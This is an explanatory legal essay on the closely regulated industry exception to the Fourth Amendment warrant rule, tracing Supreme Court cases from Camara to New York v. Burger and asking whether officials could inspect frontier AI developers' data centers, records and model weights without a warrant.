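# The Closely Regulated Industry Exception and Warrantless Inspection of Frontier AI Developers

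## The warrant rule for business inspections

In the United States, government inspectors usually need a warrant from a judge to search the private parts of a business against the owner's wishes. The closely regulated industry exception lets them inspect certain businesses without a warrant or notice, on the theory that people who choose a heavily supervised trade have a reduced expectation of privacy in it. The Supreme Court has recognized four such trades: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards.

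Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, do not belong to any of the closely regulated industries. Lawmakers who want officials to inspect them have to start from the ordinary warrant rule, which already gives inspectors several ways to gain entry.

### What the Fourth Amendment protects

The Fourth Amendment protects people's right to be "secure in their persons, houses, papers, and effects" and forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures." A warrant requires "probable cause" and must describe the place officials may search and the things they may seize. The Amendment binds states and cities as well as the federal government.

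A warrant is a judge's written permission to search. To get one, officials must show the judge probable cause, which in a criminal case means good reason to believe that the goods or evidence they want are in the particular place they want to search. Police looking for stolen property cannot get a warrant to search a whole city in the hope of finding it.

Officials can conduct a "search" just by reading a company's records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered police checks of hotel guest registers. The appeals court had reasoned that the registers were the hotels' private property, so the hotels could keep others from prying into them. Courts also ask whether someone has a "reasonable expectation of privacy" in what officials want to see, which roughly means that the person expects privacy and society accepts that expectation as fair.

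The U.S. Supreme Court applied this principle to the workplace in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). A safety inspector needs no warrant to look at what any member of the public can see. Employees may report what they observe on the job, and the government may use their reports. But an owner who lets staff work in areas closed to the public does not thereby open those areas to government agents. On that reasoning, an official could test a public chatbot through an ordinary account or listen to a whistleblower without a warrant, but could not inspect the developer's internal systems on the same basis.

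Before the Revolution, British customs officers carried writs of assistance, which gave them sweeping power to search for smuggled goods, and colonial merchants felt the intrusion keenly. Because of this history, the Court in *Barlow's* found it untenable to read the Fourth Amendment as protecting only homes.

### How the rule reached inspectors

For a time, inspectors enforcing housing and health codes did not need warrants. In *Frank v. Maryland* (1959), the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold the conviction of a Baltimore homeowner for refusing to admit a health inspector who had no warrant. The majority thought such visits touched only the edge of what the Constitution protects, because the inspector was looking for substandard conditions, not evidence of a crime.

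Eight years later, the U.S. Supreme Court changed its position in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). A San Francisco inspector on a routine annual visit learned that a tenant named Camara was living in the back of his ground-floor premises, allegedly violating the building's occupancy permit. Camara refused to let inspectors in three times in November 1963 because they had no warrant. The city arrested him and charged him under its housing code, which punished refusal with up to six months in jail and a $500 fine.

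The Court agreed that a housing inspection is less hostile than a police search, but it still found it odd that people should have the Amendment's full protection only when officials suspect them of a crime. It was also troubled that Camara had to refuse entry and risk a conviction to find out whether the code required an inspection of his rooms, how far the inspector could go, and whether anyone had authorized the visit.

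San Francisco argued that public health depended on these inspections. The Court accepted their importance but said the question was whether a warrant requirement would frustrate the purpose of the search, and nobody had shown that it would. Much of the later argument over surprise inspections depends on the same test.

Camara argued that inspectors should need probable cause to believe that a particular dwelling violated the code. The Court in *Camara* rejected that demand because it would have ended routine inspections, in which a city inspects a whole district because it does not know which buildings have faulty wiring. The Court instead adapted probable cause so that a judge may issue an administrative warrant, without suspicion of the particular occupant, if the inspection follows "reasonable legislative or administrative standards," such as the time since the last visit, the type of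 building or the condition of the area. The Court justified this lower standard by the long public acceptance of such inspections, the lack of any other effective way to find hidden hazards, and the limited invasion of privacy when inspectors are not looking for evidence of crime.

On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to business premises in *See v. Seattle* (1967). See had been convicted of refusing to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse during a citywide round of inspections, and the Court reversed the conviction. It reasoned partly from the law on administrative subpoenas, which are an agency's written demands for records. A company that receives one can have a judge review it before facing any penalty for refusing. The Court saw no reason to give a business less protection when an inspector comes in person.

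Justice Tom Clark dissented for three members of the Court in both cases and thought the new warrants were a charade. If a judge must approve any building that fits the city's plan, he argued, officials will have "boxcar warrants" printed in pads of a thousand, with a space for the street number. He also doubted that people would keep cooperating. Under Portland's voluntary program, residents had refused entry in 2,540 of 16,171 calls, about one in six, while San Francisco, where the law required people to admit inspectors, had recorded fewer than ten refusals in a year.

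Clark had a point about the judge's role, because a judge has little reason to refuse a warrant when the inspection plan is sound. But *Barlow's* shows that a judge can catch an inspection the agency has not justified. In 1975 an inspector from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) asked to search a plumbing and electrical business in Pocatello, Idaho, that had "simply turned up" in the agency's selection process. When OSHA sought a court order for the inspection, it said the visit was part of a program, but it neither described the program nor explained why this firm fell within it. A proper warrant would have required both and told the owner what the inspector could examine. By five votes to three, the Court held that OSHA needed a warrant or its equivalent.

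### The lawful ways in

An inspector can gain access to a business or its records in several ways, which differ mainly in who approves the search and how much warning the business gets.

| Route | Who decides | When | Is the business warned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The owner or manager | When the inspector asks | Only by the request itself, unless the agency calls ahead |
| Emergency | The inspector, subject to later review in court | On the spot | No |
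| Administrative warrant, sought after a refusal | A judge | Between the first visit and the second | Yes, by the first visit |
| Ex parte warrant | A judge who hears only from the agency | Before the inspector arrives or returns | No |
| Administrative subpoena | The agency issues it; a neutral decision-maker rules on any objection | Before any penalty for refusing | Yes, in writing |
| Closely regulated industry exception | The legislature, by statute; the inspector then acts under it | No approval of the individual visit | Not necessarily |

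The Court in *Barlow's* expected the great majority of businesses to consent to inspection without a warrant, and the government had not shown a widespread pattern of refusals. The Court acknowledged that its decision might lead more businesses to refuse.

The emergency exception to the warrant requirement is narrow. *Camara* cites the seizure of unwholesome food, the destruction of tubercular cattle and health quarantines as examples of what courts had traditionally allowed without a warrant. Routine inspections do not qualify, because there is usually no urgent need to inspect on a particular day.

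A warrant requirement still allows surprise inspections, because a judge can issue a warrant ex parte, meaning after hearing from only one side. *See* had acknowledged that surprise can be crucial when inspecting a business, and left room for warrants issued before anyone has refused entry. In *Barlow's*, the Labor Department argued that a warrant requirement would give employers time to correct or disguise violations. The Court replied that an inspector who had been turned away could get an ex parte warrant and return without further notice. OSHA's 1972 manual had gone further, telling staff to get a warrant before the first visit if they expected a refusal.

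Subpoenas suit records better than buildings. In many cases, an official can issue one by filling in a simple form, without suspecting a violation. A 2002 Justice Department report cited in *Patel* counted about 335 separate federal powers to issue them. The recipient is entitled to precompliance review, which means a neutral decision-maker can hear objections before the recipient faces a penalty. In a case described by the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Delaware (2026), Homeland Security investigators demanded records about several named businesses from Delaware's labor department. The department refused, and the government went to court. On April 13, 2026, a federal judge enforced the subpoena after finding that the investigation had a legitimate purpose and that the records were relevant. A recipient can therefore delay even an enforceable subpoena by refusing to comply until a court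 rules.

Licensing may offer another basis for inspecting AI developers without a warrant. *See* declined to question licensing programs that require an inspection before a company opens for business or markets a product, and left challenges to them for case-by-case decision. A law that made inspection a condition of releasing an AI model would resemble those programs more than it would resemble a fire inspector's unannounced visit.

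### When a judge refuses

Administrative warrants are easier to get than criminal ones, so officials have a reason to seek them beyond their proper use. *In re Sealed Search Warrant Application*, a 2025 case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, involved one such attempt. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wanted to enter a private business, including its locked rooms, to find and seize people who might be in the country unlawfully. It also wanted to investigate whether the business made a practice of employing them.

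ICE relied on a 1981 appeals court decision, *Blackie's House of Beef v. Castillo*, that had allowed a similar warrant. Magistrate Judge Andrew Edison declined to follow it. Employers faced no penalty for hiring unauthorized workers in 1981, but Congress created civil and criminal penalties in 1986, so Edison concluded that the proposed search was now "inherently criminal." He added that federal criminal procedure already provides a warrant for finding and seizing a person. ICE had identified particular workers, but its draft warrant would have let agents look anywhere for anyone they believed to be unauthorized. Edison considered this a general warrant, which the Fourth Amendment forbids.

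According to the lawyer Buchanan in *Understanding ICE Warrants*, the government then took a nearly identical application to another judge, who sent the matter back to Edison, and Edison criticized the government for forum-shopping. The legal blog Inside Privacy dates the second refusal to June 9, 2025.

Other courts need not follow a magistrate judge's decision, and at least two federal appeals courts have accepted such warrants. The magistrate judge's reasoning about criminal penalties is also hard to reconcile with *Camara*, where the Court approved administrative warrants even though it noted that cities commonly enforce housing codes through criminal prosecution. ICE's purpose, which was to seize people and build a case against their employer, is a stronger basis for the decision. This probably means that criminal penalties alone in an AI law would not rule out administrative warrants,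 but that an agency could lose access to them if it used inspections to gather evidence for a prosecution.

The administrative warrants in *Camara* and *Barlow's* come from a judge. Buchanan points out that ICE also uses the term "administrative warrant" for a document that its own officers sign. That document gives agents no right to enter the nonpublic parts of a workplace without consent.

On September 21, 2026, a federal judge in Alabama temporarily halted an alleged policy of letting immigration agents enter nonpublic areas of private construction sites without consent or a warrant, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Garcia Venegas v. Homan*. The judge found that the policy likely violated the Fourth Amendment and a federal statute. The government's motion for reconsideration was still pending in early November.

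### What there is to inspect at an AI developer

A fire inspector in 1967 looked at wiring and exits. An inspector of a frontier AI developer would have more to examine, and most of it is invisible from outside. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that risk arises from how a company's digital systems, computing hardware and governance interact, and that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. They want independent auditors to interview staff and to see model internals, training processes, governance records and how computing power is allocated. They propose private auditors, but a government inspector would want much the same access.

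Some of these are places, such as the data centers that hold the chips used to train and run the models. An inspector might visit one to count hardware or check who can access it. Security controls, which keep outsiders and unauthorized employees away from sensitive systems, are also hard to judge from documents alone.

Much of the rest is records. Training logs record what a company trained, when, and with how much computing power. Test results show what a model could do and how it behaved before release. Safety records include incident reports and the reasons for deploying a model. An agency could subpoena any of these, though the subpoena would have to be specific. In *Barlow's*, the Court warned that defining the scope of a search is particularly important when it involves documents, and rejected the Labor Department's claim that its inspectors could review a broad range of company records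 without a warrant.

Model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model, are the awkward case. In principle an agency could demand them like any other file. But Brundage and colleagues count theft of a model among the main risks that an audit should address, and a copy on a government server could also be stolen. They suggest letting some auditors see sensitive material only on the company's premises, under strict confidentiality terms. Officials conducting an inspection designed that way would have to enter the premises, which again raises the question of what legal authorization they need.

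Officials could already examine a frontier AI developer's systems and records with a judge's approval, and an ex parte warrant could let them do so without notifying the company first. The open question is whether a law could let them arrive unannounced at a developer's office or data center and inspect its systems and records without a warrant. If there were no emergency and the company did not consent, the government's best argument for that power would be the closely regulated industry exception.

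## How the exception began with liquor, guns and mines

The Supreme Court built the closely regulated industry exception in four decisions between 1970 and 1981, and the government lost two of them. In the first case, the Court accepted that Congress could send inspectors into liquor businesses without a warrant, but it ruled against the agents who had broken into one.

### The locked liquor storeroom

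The U.S. Supreme Court case *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970) began when a federal tax agent attended a party as a guest. The caterer held a New York liquor license and a federal tax stamp for liquor dealers. The agent suspected that someone had refilled the liquor bottles, which federal law prohibited. A week later, three revenue agents and a county policeman came to inspect, according to the caterer's lawyer in the oral argument transcript.

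Another party was under way when the agents inspected the cellar without the manager's consent. They then asked to see the locked liquor storeroom, about 75 feet from the ballroom entrance, according to the appeals court's opinion on Justia. Only the company's president, Rozzo, could authorize opening it. Rozzo came and asked whether they had a warrant. They told him they did not need one, and when he still refused to open the room, an agent broke the lock. The agents took the bottles they suspected, and the caterer sued to get them back and keep them out of evidence.

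The agents relied on two statutes. One let Treasury officials "enter during business hours the premises (including places of storage)" of a liquor dealer to examine the liquor and the records that dealers had to keep. The other applied to any building that held taxable goods. Officials could enter it in the daytime, or at night if it was open, "so far as it may be necessary" to examine the goods. A third statute set a $500 penalty for refusing to admit them.

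The government defended the search by citing older laws. An English law of 1660 had let officials enter brewing houses on demand, and Massachusetts had passed a similar law in 1692. In 1791, the year the states ratified the Fourth Amendment, Congress gave federal officers broad power to inspect distilleries without a warrant. The caterer's lawyer replied that the law had also consistently provided a way to get a warrant. The Court sided with the government on this point, holding that the warrant rule it had announced for businesses in *See* did not apply to liquor and that Congress could give inspectors whatever powers it thought necessary "to meet the evils at hand."

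The caterer won anyway, because Congress had not authorized forced entry without a warrant. The Court explained that the ordinary Fourth Amendment restrictions apply where Congress authorizes inspections but makes no rules about how inspectors must proceed. Congress had set a $500 penalty for refusing an inspection, and the Court would not read into that a power to break down doors, which it thought American tradition strongly opposed. So a statute that only punishes refusal does not let inspectors force their way in without a warrant. The Court did not have to decide whether Congress could have authorized them to do so.

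Three justices dissented. Chief Justice Warren Burger pointed out that the $500 penalty was the price of four or five cases of spirits, so a dealer with a large illegal stock would happily pay it to keep the agents out. He also thought a power to inspect was meaningless if agents could not open closets and storerooms. He was right that the penalty was too low, but Congress could raise it, and the agents could have asked a judge for a warrant.

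Lower courts have found other limits on the power. In *United States v. Hofbrauhaus of Hartford, Inc.*, published by Midpage, a federal district court held that the liquor statutes authorized inspection only of specific objects in the place where the dealer kept the liquor, not a general search. Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Fourth Amendment Walks Into a Bar* (2026) describes a federal ruling that Michigan's liquor inspection law is unconstitutional.

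### The gun dealer and the reasons for surprise

The defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Biswell* (1972) ran a pawn shop and had a federal license to sell sporting weapons. A Treasury agent and a city policeman visited him, and the agent looked through his books and asked to see a locked storeroom where he kept guns. Biswell asked whether the agent had a warrant. The agent did not, but he gave Biswell a copy of the inspection section of the Gun Control Act of 1968. "Well, that's what it says so I guess it's okay," Biswell replied, and unlocked the door. The agent found two sawed-off rifles that Biswell had no license to possess. Biswell was convicted of dealing in such weapons without paying a special tax of $200 a year.

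The inspection section closely followed the liquor statute. Officials could enter a dealer's premises, including places of storage, during business hours to examine required records and "any firearms or ammunition kept or stored" there. The appeals court held the section unconstitutional in an opinion by Tom Clark, a retired Supreme Court justice sitting as an appeals judge. Clark had dissented when the Supreme Court first required warrants for inspections.

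The Supreme Court reversed that decision without claiming that Biswell had freely consented. It compared him to a householder who steps aside for an officer with a warrant, because in both cases the officer has legal authority whether or not the owner agrees. The statute provided that authority for inspecting gun dealers, and this was enough because the inspections were "carefully limited in time, place, and scope."

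One of the Court's two main reasons was that the dealer had chosen his trade. Anyone who takes a federal license to sell guns knows that officials will inspect the records and the stock. The government also sent every licensee an updated compilation of the rules each year, including the limits on inspectors' powers. The Court therefore thought an inspection posed only a limited threat to any privacy a dealer could justifiably expect.

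The other reason was deterrence. The inspectors in *See* were looking for building code violations, which an owner could not easily hide or quickly fix, so waiting for a warrant did little harm. A dealer can move guns, however, and the Court concluded that "unannounced, even frequent, inspections are essential" if dealers are to believe they might be caught. It added that a warrant flexible enough to allow such inspections would give the dealer very little protection.

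The need for surprise explains why dealers should get no warning, but it doesn't justify inspecting them without a warrant. The Court did not discuss whether ex parte warrants, which a judge can issue without notifying the dealer, would have been enough. Its last argument was better, that a warrant gives little protection if it lets officials inspect at any time and as often as they like.

The Court admitted that federal gun regulation was "not as deeply rooted in history" as liquor regulation. It relied instead on the importance of inspections, which helped keep gun sales traceable and guns away from dangerous buyers.

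Justice William Douglas, who had written *Colonnade*, dissented. He thought any search over the owner's objection was forcible, whether or not anyone broke a lock. He argued that because the two statutes were almost identical, Congress must have ruled out forced searches in both. Under the majority's view, an inspector can tell a dealer that refusing is a crime, as it was under the Gun Control Act, but cannot use physical force to enter unless the law allows it. That distinction may matter little to a dealer facing prosecution.

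### Why workplace safety inspections fell outside

In *Barlow's* (1978), the Labor Department asked the U.S. Supreme Court to apply the same reasoning to almost every employer in the country. Its inspectors could "enter without delay and at reasonable times" any factory, construction site or other place where an employee worked. They could examine all relevant conditions and equipment and question owners and workers in private. The main limit was that they had to act reasonably.

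The Court refused to extend the exception that far. It described liquor and guns as unusual trades with "a long tradition of close government supervision," so anyone entering them already knew what to expect. This somewhat overstated the history of gun regulation. Six years earlier, in an opinion also written by Justice Byron White, the Court had upheld the gun law while conceding that its history was relatively short.

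The Labor Department wanted to extend the exception to business in general, which would have made it the rule. As evidence of a similar tradition of regulation, the department cited the Walsh-Healey Act, a 1936 law that set minimum wages and maximum hours for companies with government contracts. The Court was not persuaded that such a law had prepared all American businesses for detailed supervision of working conditions. Nor did it accept that people consent to searches simply by running a business that affects interstate commerce, since hardly any business can avoid doing so.

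The Court also worried that the statute gave inspectors, especially those in the field, "almost unbridled discretion" over when and whom to search, with no judge to review their choices.

The department's remaining argument was that inspections needed surprise, which had succeeded for guns. The Court answered it partly with the department's own rules. When an employer turned an inspector away, the regulations required officials to seek "compulsory process," meaning a court order, and the procedure they used against Barlow gave him notice. By 1977 the department had also dropped its 1972 instruction on ex parte warrants, which are issued without notice to the employer. The Court reasoned that surprise could not be as vital as officials claimed if they were willing to wait and give notice. It added that they could write a new regulation expressly allowing ex parte warrants if surprise was vital.

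Justice John Paul Stevens doubted that employers would keep consenting to inspections once they knew they could refuse. If refusals rose, inspectors might have to get a warrant before every visit. Nobody knew how many employers would refuse, and Stevens would have left that judgment to Congress.

The Constitution permitted ex parte warrants, which are issued without notice, but OSHA still needed a clear legal basis for requesting them. Six months after the decision, a federal district court ruled that the existing regulation gave the Labor Secretary no authority to seek them, and it issued a preliminary injunction (OSHA, 1980).

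Stevens also warned that the decision cast doubt on inspection powers in many other federal laws, including those for mines. A July 1978 comment in the Environmental Law Reporter, *Supreme Court Invalidates Warrantless Entry Under OSHA*, similarly said in its subtitle that the decision threatened the enforcement of environmental laws. The majority had tried to head off this concern by saying that the validity of warrantless inspections would depend on each statute's enforcement needs and privacy protections, a principle the Court had to apply three years later.

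### Mines and the fixed schedule

The Waukesha Lime and Stone Company dug limestone from two open pits in Wisconsin, blasting rock from the walls about three times a day. In April 1978 a federal inspector cited it for 25 safety and health violations. He returned in July to see whether the company had corrected them. After about an hour its president, Douglas Dewey, told him to stop until he had a warrant. The inspector left and cited the company for stopping the inspection. An administrative law judge upheld a $1,000 penalty, and the Labor Secretary sued to stop the company from refusing inspections again.

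The statute at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) gave inspectors "a right of entry to, upon, or through any coal or other mine" and required that "no advance notice of an inspection shall be provided to any person." Unlike the workplace safety law, it set a minimum number of visits, which was four a year for each underground mine and two for each surface mine. Mines that gave off explosive gas got a visit every 5, 10 or 15 days, at irregular intervals. Inspectors also had to return after finding violations, and to come immediately if miners reported an imminent danger.

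The Court upheld the inspections, in part because the schedule kept inspectors from choosing which mines to visit. The safety standards were also in the law and the regulations, so owners knew what inspectors would be looking for. A mine operator "cannot help but be aware" that inspections will happen. In the Court's view, the operator would have learned little from a warrant that the statute had not already made clear.

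Quarry inspections differed sharply from the OSHA inspections in the earlier workplace case. At the U.S. Supreme Court oral argument in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the government's lawyer, Kenneth Geller, said OSHA inspected only about 80,000 of the six million businesses it covered each year. An employer had no reason to know why an inspector had come. A quarry owner saw inspectors every few months, and the same man had made all the quarry inspections in Waukesha's county for the previous five years.

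The two laws were more alike on surprise inspections than their different outcomes suggest, since both penalized people who gave advance notice. But in the mining case the Court deferred to Congress, citing a Senate report on the "notorious ease" with which mine operators can hide hazards from an inspector they expect. Geller gave the example of Waukesha, where the inspector wanted to check levels of silica dust, which can cause a serious lung disease. The company could have lowered them temporarily by opening the windows or turning off the machines. He also described the 1976 Scotia mine disaster, which killed 23 miners and three inspectors. Evidence showed that the operator had been altering the ventilation after inspectors left and making it look adequate.

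Justice Potter Stewart, the only justice to side with the quarry, replied that a judge could issue a warrant without notice, so requiring one would not warn anybody. Geller answered that some 1,900 inspectors had made more than 120,000 inspections the year before, and getting a warrant before each would have been an enormous task. This is a respectable reason to do without warrants, but it concerns workload rather than secrecy.

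The Court also read the law as forbidding inspectors to force their way in when an operator refused entry. Instead, the Labor Secretary had to ask a federal court for an injunction against future refusals. Nothing in the text prohibited forced entry, as the quarry's lawyer, Francis Croak, pointed out. Geller replied that the liquor case had settled that inspectors may not use force where Congress provides other remedies for refusal and does not mention force.

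The Court counted this lawsuit as a protection for the operator, who could argue that the search went beyond the agency's authority or ask the judge to protect particular secrets. In an earlier case, *Stoudt's Ferry*, a court had ordered inspectors to keep a mine's trade secrets confidential. Geller argued that an ordinary warrant would not have required that confidentiality.

Croak objected that the hearing would be about whether his client had let the inspector in, and that an injunction forbidding all future refusals amounted to a permanent search warrant. The company also faced a penalty for having refused. He was right that this was not the same as having a judge approve each visit. The arrangement had a drawback for the government too, because a mine that refused would have time to tidy up while the parties argued in court. An ex parte warrant would have preserved surprise better. The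 mining law relied mainly on making refusal expensive and, after an injunction, making any further refusal unlawful.

### Does an industry need a long history of regulation?

*Barlow's* had described the exception as one for trades with a long tradition of supervision. The quarry's one good remaining argument was that it fell outside the exception because Congress had regulated quarries only since 1966. The trial court had ruled for the company on that ground.

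The Supreme Court rejected this reading. It held that the "pervasiveness and regularity" of federal regulation is what ultimately matters. How long an industry has been regulated will often be an important factor in deciding whether the regulation is pervasive, but it cannot be the only test. As support, the Court cited the gun case, in which it had upheld inspections under a law passed in 1968.

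If the quarry were right, the Court wrote, "new or emerging industries" could never be subject to warrantless searches, "even under the most carefully structured inspection program," merely because of "the recent vintage of regulation." This would include industries like nuclear power "that pose enormous potential safety and health problems." The Court called such results absurd.

The Court's remark about nuclear inspections was dictum, which later courts may find persuasive but do not have to follow. Nobody had asked the Court to rule on that question, and it could have upheld the mine inspections without mentioning it. The rule that the remark illustrates has more authority, because to decide the case the Court had to hold that the short history of federal quarry regulation did not rule out warrantless inspections.

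At the argument, Geller raised the example of nuclear power, and Croak immediately agreed that warrantless inspection of nuclear plants would be lawful, even in the industry's first year. He distinguished them from quarries because the government had started the nuclear industry and controlled it "from day one," and companies needed a federal license even to obtain some of the materials. Most industries begin in private hands, and Congress regulates them later, if at all.

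The quarry is therefore a better precedent for an industry that existed before its regulators did. Waukesha's pits had operated since about the turn of the century. But by 1978 federal officials had been inspecting quarries for over a decade, and Wisconsin had inspected this one since 1922, although Croak said the state's visits were much like its inspections of department stores. The decision establishes that a long federal history is unnecessary, but not that Congress can authorize warrantless inspections of an industry as soon as it first regulates it.

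Justice Stewart asked Geller almost that question. Geller said yes, provided there was an urgent federal interest, a real need to search without a warrant, and enough protection for privacy in the statute. The Court's opinion did not go that far, but Stewart feared that it had come close. He wrote in dissent that Congress could now "define any industry as dangerous," regulate it heavily and then search its members without warrants. Congress would then be able to take away, one industry at a time, a protection that the Court had not let it take away from all businesses at once.

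### The owner's choice and the danger of the trade

The four cases offer two reasons why a business might lose the protection of a warrant. One is that its owner chose a trade in which inspections are normal. The other is that the trade is so dangerous, or so important to public safety, that inspectors need to arrive without warning. Geller told the Court that liquor and guns were two separate exceptions. For liquor, the long history had been enough, while for guns the Court had asked whether searches without warrants were necessary.

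The choice argument works best when the rules come first, because someone who applies for a gun license today knows about the inspections and can sell something else. It works badly for a person already in business when Congress passes the law, as the quarry's owner was. Stewart objected that an owner can hardly have agreed to restrictions that did not exist when he started. Geller answered that owners who dislike new rules are free to close, and that gun dealers had faced the same choice in 1968. But by that reasoning, any business that stays open after a law passes has consented to it, and the Court had refused to accept such weak consent in *Barlow's*. Stevens had gone further in his dissent there, calling consent fictional for gun dealers as well.

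Justifying inspections by danger avoids this difficulty, because a mine that opened before the law was passed is just as dangerous as one that opened after. But it is hard to say which industries this argument would exclude. Croak said that construction had a higher accident rate than surface mining, yet inspectors needed a warrant for building sites. Justice William Rehnquist asked about organized crime, which was dangerous and which the government had regulated heavily for decades. Geller replied that mine inspectors were checking compliance with safety rules, not gathering evidence of crimes. Rehnquist voted for the government but did not join the Court's reasoning, relying instead on the quarry being largely visible from outside.

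In the mining case the Court relied on both arguments without ranking them. It stressed the industry's "notorious history of serious accidents" and the fact that owners knew inspections were coming, which is the part of the choice argument that still applies when nobody has really chosen. The three criteria for warrantless inspections that the Court later drew from these cases also combine the two arguments. The nuclear remark takes the danger argument furthest, since it refers to *potential* safety and health problems, which can exist before anyone has been hurt.

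## New York v. Burger and its three criteria

By 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court had accepted warrantless inspections of liquor dealers, gun dealers and mines, but each decision rested on a different mix of reasons, and lower courts had no single test for new inspection laws. The Court provided one in *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a Brooklyn junkyard. Under *Burger*, a court first decides whether the industry is closely regulated. If it is, the inspection law must meet three criteria for officials to inspect without a warrant.

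### The inspection of Burger's yard

Joseph Burger dismantled cars and sold the parts at his yard, an open lot behind a high metal fence. Around noon on November 17, 1982, five plainclothes officers from the New York City police's Auto Crimes Division entered the yard. The division inspected five to ten such businesses a day, apparently choosing them from a list that detectives had compiled. The court record did not make clear why the officers chose Burger's yard that day.

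The officers asked Burger for his license and his "police book," in which state law required dismantlers to record the cars and major parts they acquired and what became of them. He said he had neither. The officers said they would inspect the yard, and he did not object. They copied identification numbers from several vehicles and parts, ran them through a police computer and found that some of the property was stolen. They also found a wheelchair and a walker that had been in a stolen vehicle. Burger faced five counts of possessing stolen property and one of running an unregistered dismantling business.

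The officers relied on a New York statute that let "any police officer," or an agent of the state's motor vehicles commissioner, examine a dismantler's records during business hours, along with any vehicles or parts on the premises that the records had to cover. Refusing was a misdemeanor. Burger argued that the statute violated the Fourth Amendment and asked the trial court to exclude the evidence. He lost there and in the first appeals court, but in 1986 New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, ruled for him. The Supreme Court reversed that decision six to three.

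### Were junkyards closely regulated?

The rest of the test applies only if the industry is closely regulated. Justice Harry Blackmun's majority opinion relaxed the warrant and probable cause requirements only for such industries, where owners expect less privacy and the government has a stronger interest in inspecting the business. In any other industry, the ordinary warrant rule applies however well lawmakers have drafted the inspection statute.

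Blackmun started with licensing. A dismantler had to register, pay a fee, disclose certain convictions and arrests, and satisfy the commissioner that he was fit to run the business. He had to keep the police book and display his registration number at the yard, on business documents, and on the vehicles and parts he handled. Operating without registration was a felony, and other violations could bring a fine or the loss of the license. The same statute covered related trades such as scrap processors and mobile car crushers. Blackmun also listed laws from 38 other states as evidence that states generally regulated the industry closely.

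The American Civil Liberties Union objected that a few provisions did not amount to a real regulatory scheme. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the test was whether the rules were comprehensive and definite enough that an owner "cannot help but be aware" of periodic inspections, not how many pages they filled. It took the quoted phrase from the mining case.

New York had not regulated car dismantlers for long. Its statute dated from 1973, and the legislature had added the inspection clause only in 1979. Blackmun gave this little weight because cars were fairly new, so car junkyards could not have an ancient history of supervision. He also considered them "simply a new branch" of an older industry, the general junkyards and secondhand shops. According to a state court that Blackmun quoted, New York City and Brooklyn had required junk shops to keep records and allow warrantless inspections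 for at least 140 years.

A court can therefore consider the regulatory history of an older trade when a new one does similar work. The Court did not say how similar the two must be. Car dismantlers were an easy case because they did the same work with cars that junk dealers had long done with other goods. For an industry without such a predecessor, the government would have to rely on the regulation the industry already faces.

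Burger barely contested that junkyards were closely regulated. New York's highest court had never suggested otherwise, and Burger's own brief appeared to concede the point. He therefore gave the Supreme Court little reason to specify how much regulation an industry must have to count as closely regulated.

### The three criteria

The first criterion is a "substantial" government interest behind the regulation. Blackmun drew it from earlier cases in which the Court had recognized interests in protecting liquor taxes, preventing violent crime and making mines safer. New York's interest was in reducing car theft. When the governor approved the inspection clause in 1979, he said that thieves had taken more than 130,000 cars in the state in 1976, causing losses of over $225 million, and that insurance premiums were well above the national average.

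This criterion is easy to meet. In his dissent, Justice William Brennan would have required an "urgent" interest, and he read the gun and mining decisions as requiring one.

The second criterion is necessity, which the U.S. Supreme Court took from the mining case. The Court applied it in two steps, asking first whether regulating dismantlers helped reduce car theft and then whether warrantless inspections were necessary for the regulation to work.

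On the first step, Blackmun reasoned that theft is unprofitable when thieves have nobody to sell to. He stated as a fact that junkyards and dismantlers were the major market for stolen cars and parts. The state memorandum he cited was more tentative, saying "it is believed" that a major source of stolen vehicles "may involve" those passing through such dealers. He did not need firmer evidence because he asked only whether the state could rationally believe that regulation would reduce theft.

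On the second step, he noted that stolen parts often move through a yard quickly, so inspectors have to make frequent, unannounced visits to find them. He thought a warrant requirement would interfere with those inspections, for the reasons the Court had given in the gun case.

Brennan replied, as Stewart had in the mining case, that an ex parte warrant could preserve surprise. The majority did not answer him, and it accepted the state's case for necessity without requiring the state to rule out warrants, the most obvious alternative. The transcript of the oral argument in *New York v. Joseph Burger* (1987) shows that one justice asked Elizabeth Holtzman, the Brooklyn district attorney, why officers could not get an administrative warrant. She answered that New York had no procedure for issuing one. But the legislature could have created a procedure, so her answer did not show that warrants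 would have failed.

The third criterion is that the statute must be an adequate substitute for a warrant. Blackmun explained that the statute must therefore perform a warrant's two basic functions. It must give the owner notice that the search is lawful and has a defined scope, and it must limit the inspectors' discretion. He took the idea of a substitute from the mining case, and the requirement that the law limit inspections in "time, place, and scope" from the gun case.

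The majority found that New York's law met this criterion because it gave dismantlers notice of who could inspect them and what the inspectors could look at. Officers could come only during business hours, inspect only dismantlers and related businesses, and examine only the records and the vehicles or parts those records had to cover. Burger objected that the law did not limit the number of visits. Blackmun treated that as one factor to consider, and pointed out that the gun law had set no limit either.

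### When a regulatory search finds a crime

New York's highest court had struck down the statute because it thought the regulation was a cover for criminal searches. Officers could keep inspecting even when an owner had no police book. The state court reasoned that officers without records to compare with the parts in the yard could only be looking for stolen property.

The U.S. Supreme Court answered that a state can address the same problem through both regulation and criminal law. Criminal law punishes people for specific acts, while regulation sets rules for running a business and lets officials check that owners follow them. New York used both to reduce car theft, but its regulations also had the narrower goals of keeping thieves out of the trade and making cars and parts traceable. Inspecting the yard served those goals even if the owner had no record book. Blackmun added that if a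 missing book stopped the inspection, a dishonest dismantler could avoid scrutiny by keeping no records, while one who obeyed the law would face a fuller search.

At oral argument, Justice Antonin Scalia told Burger's lawyer, Stephen Mahler, that he could not see the distinction between regulatory and criminal purposes in the case. He thought the whole purpose of the records and inspections was to ensure that officials found any stolen car in the yard. Mahler replied that the state could regulate to prevent trade in stolen cars, but needed a warrant to find out whether a particular owner had one. Scalia nevertheless joined the majority.

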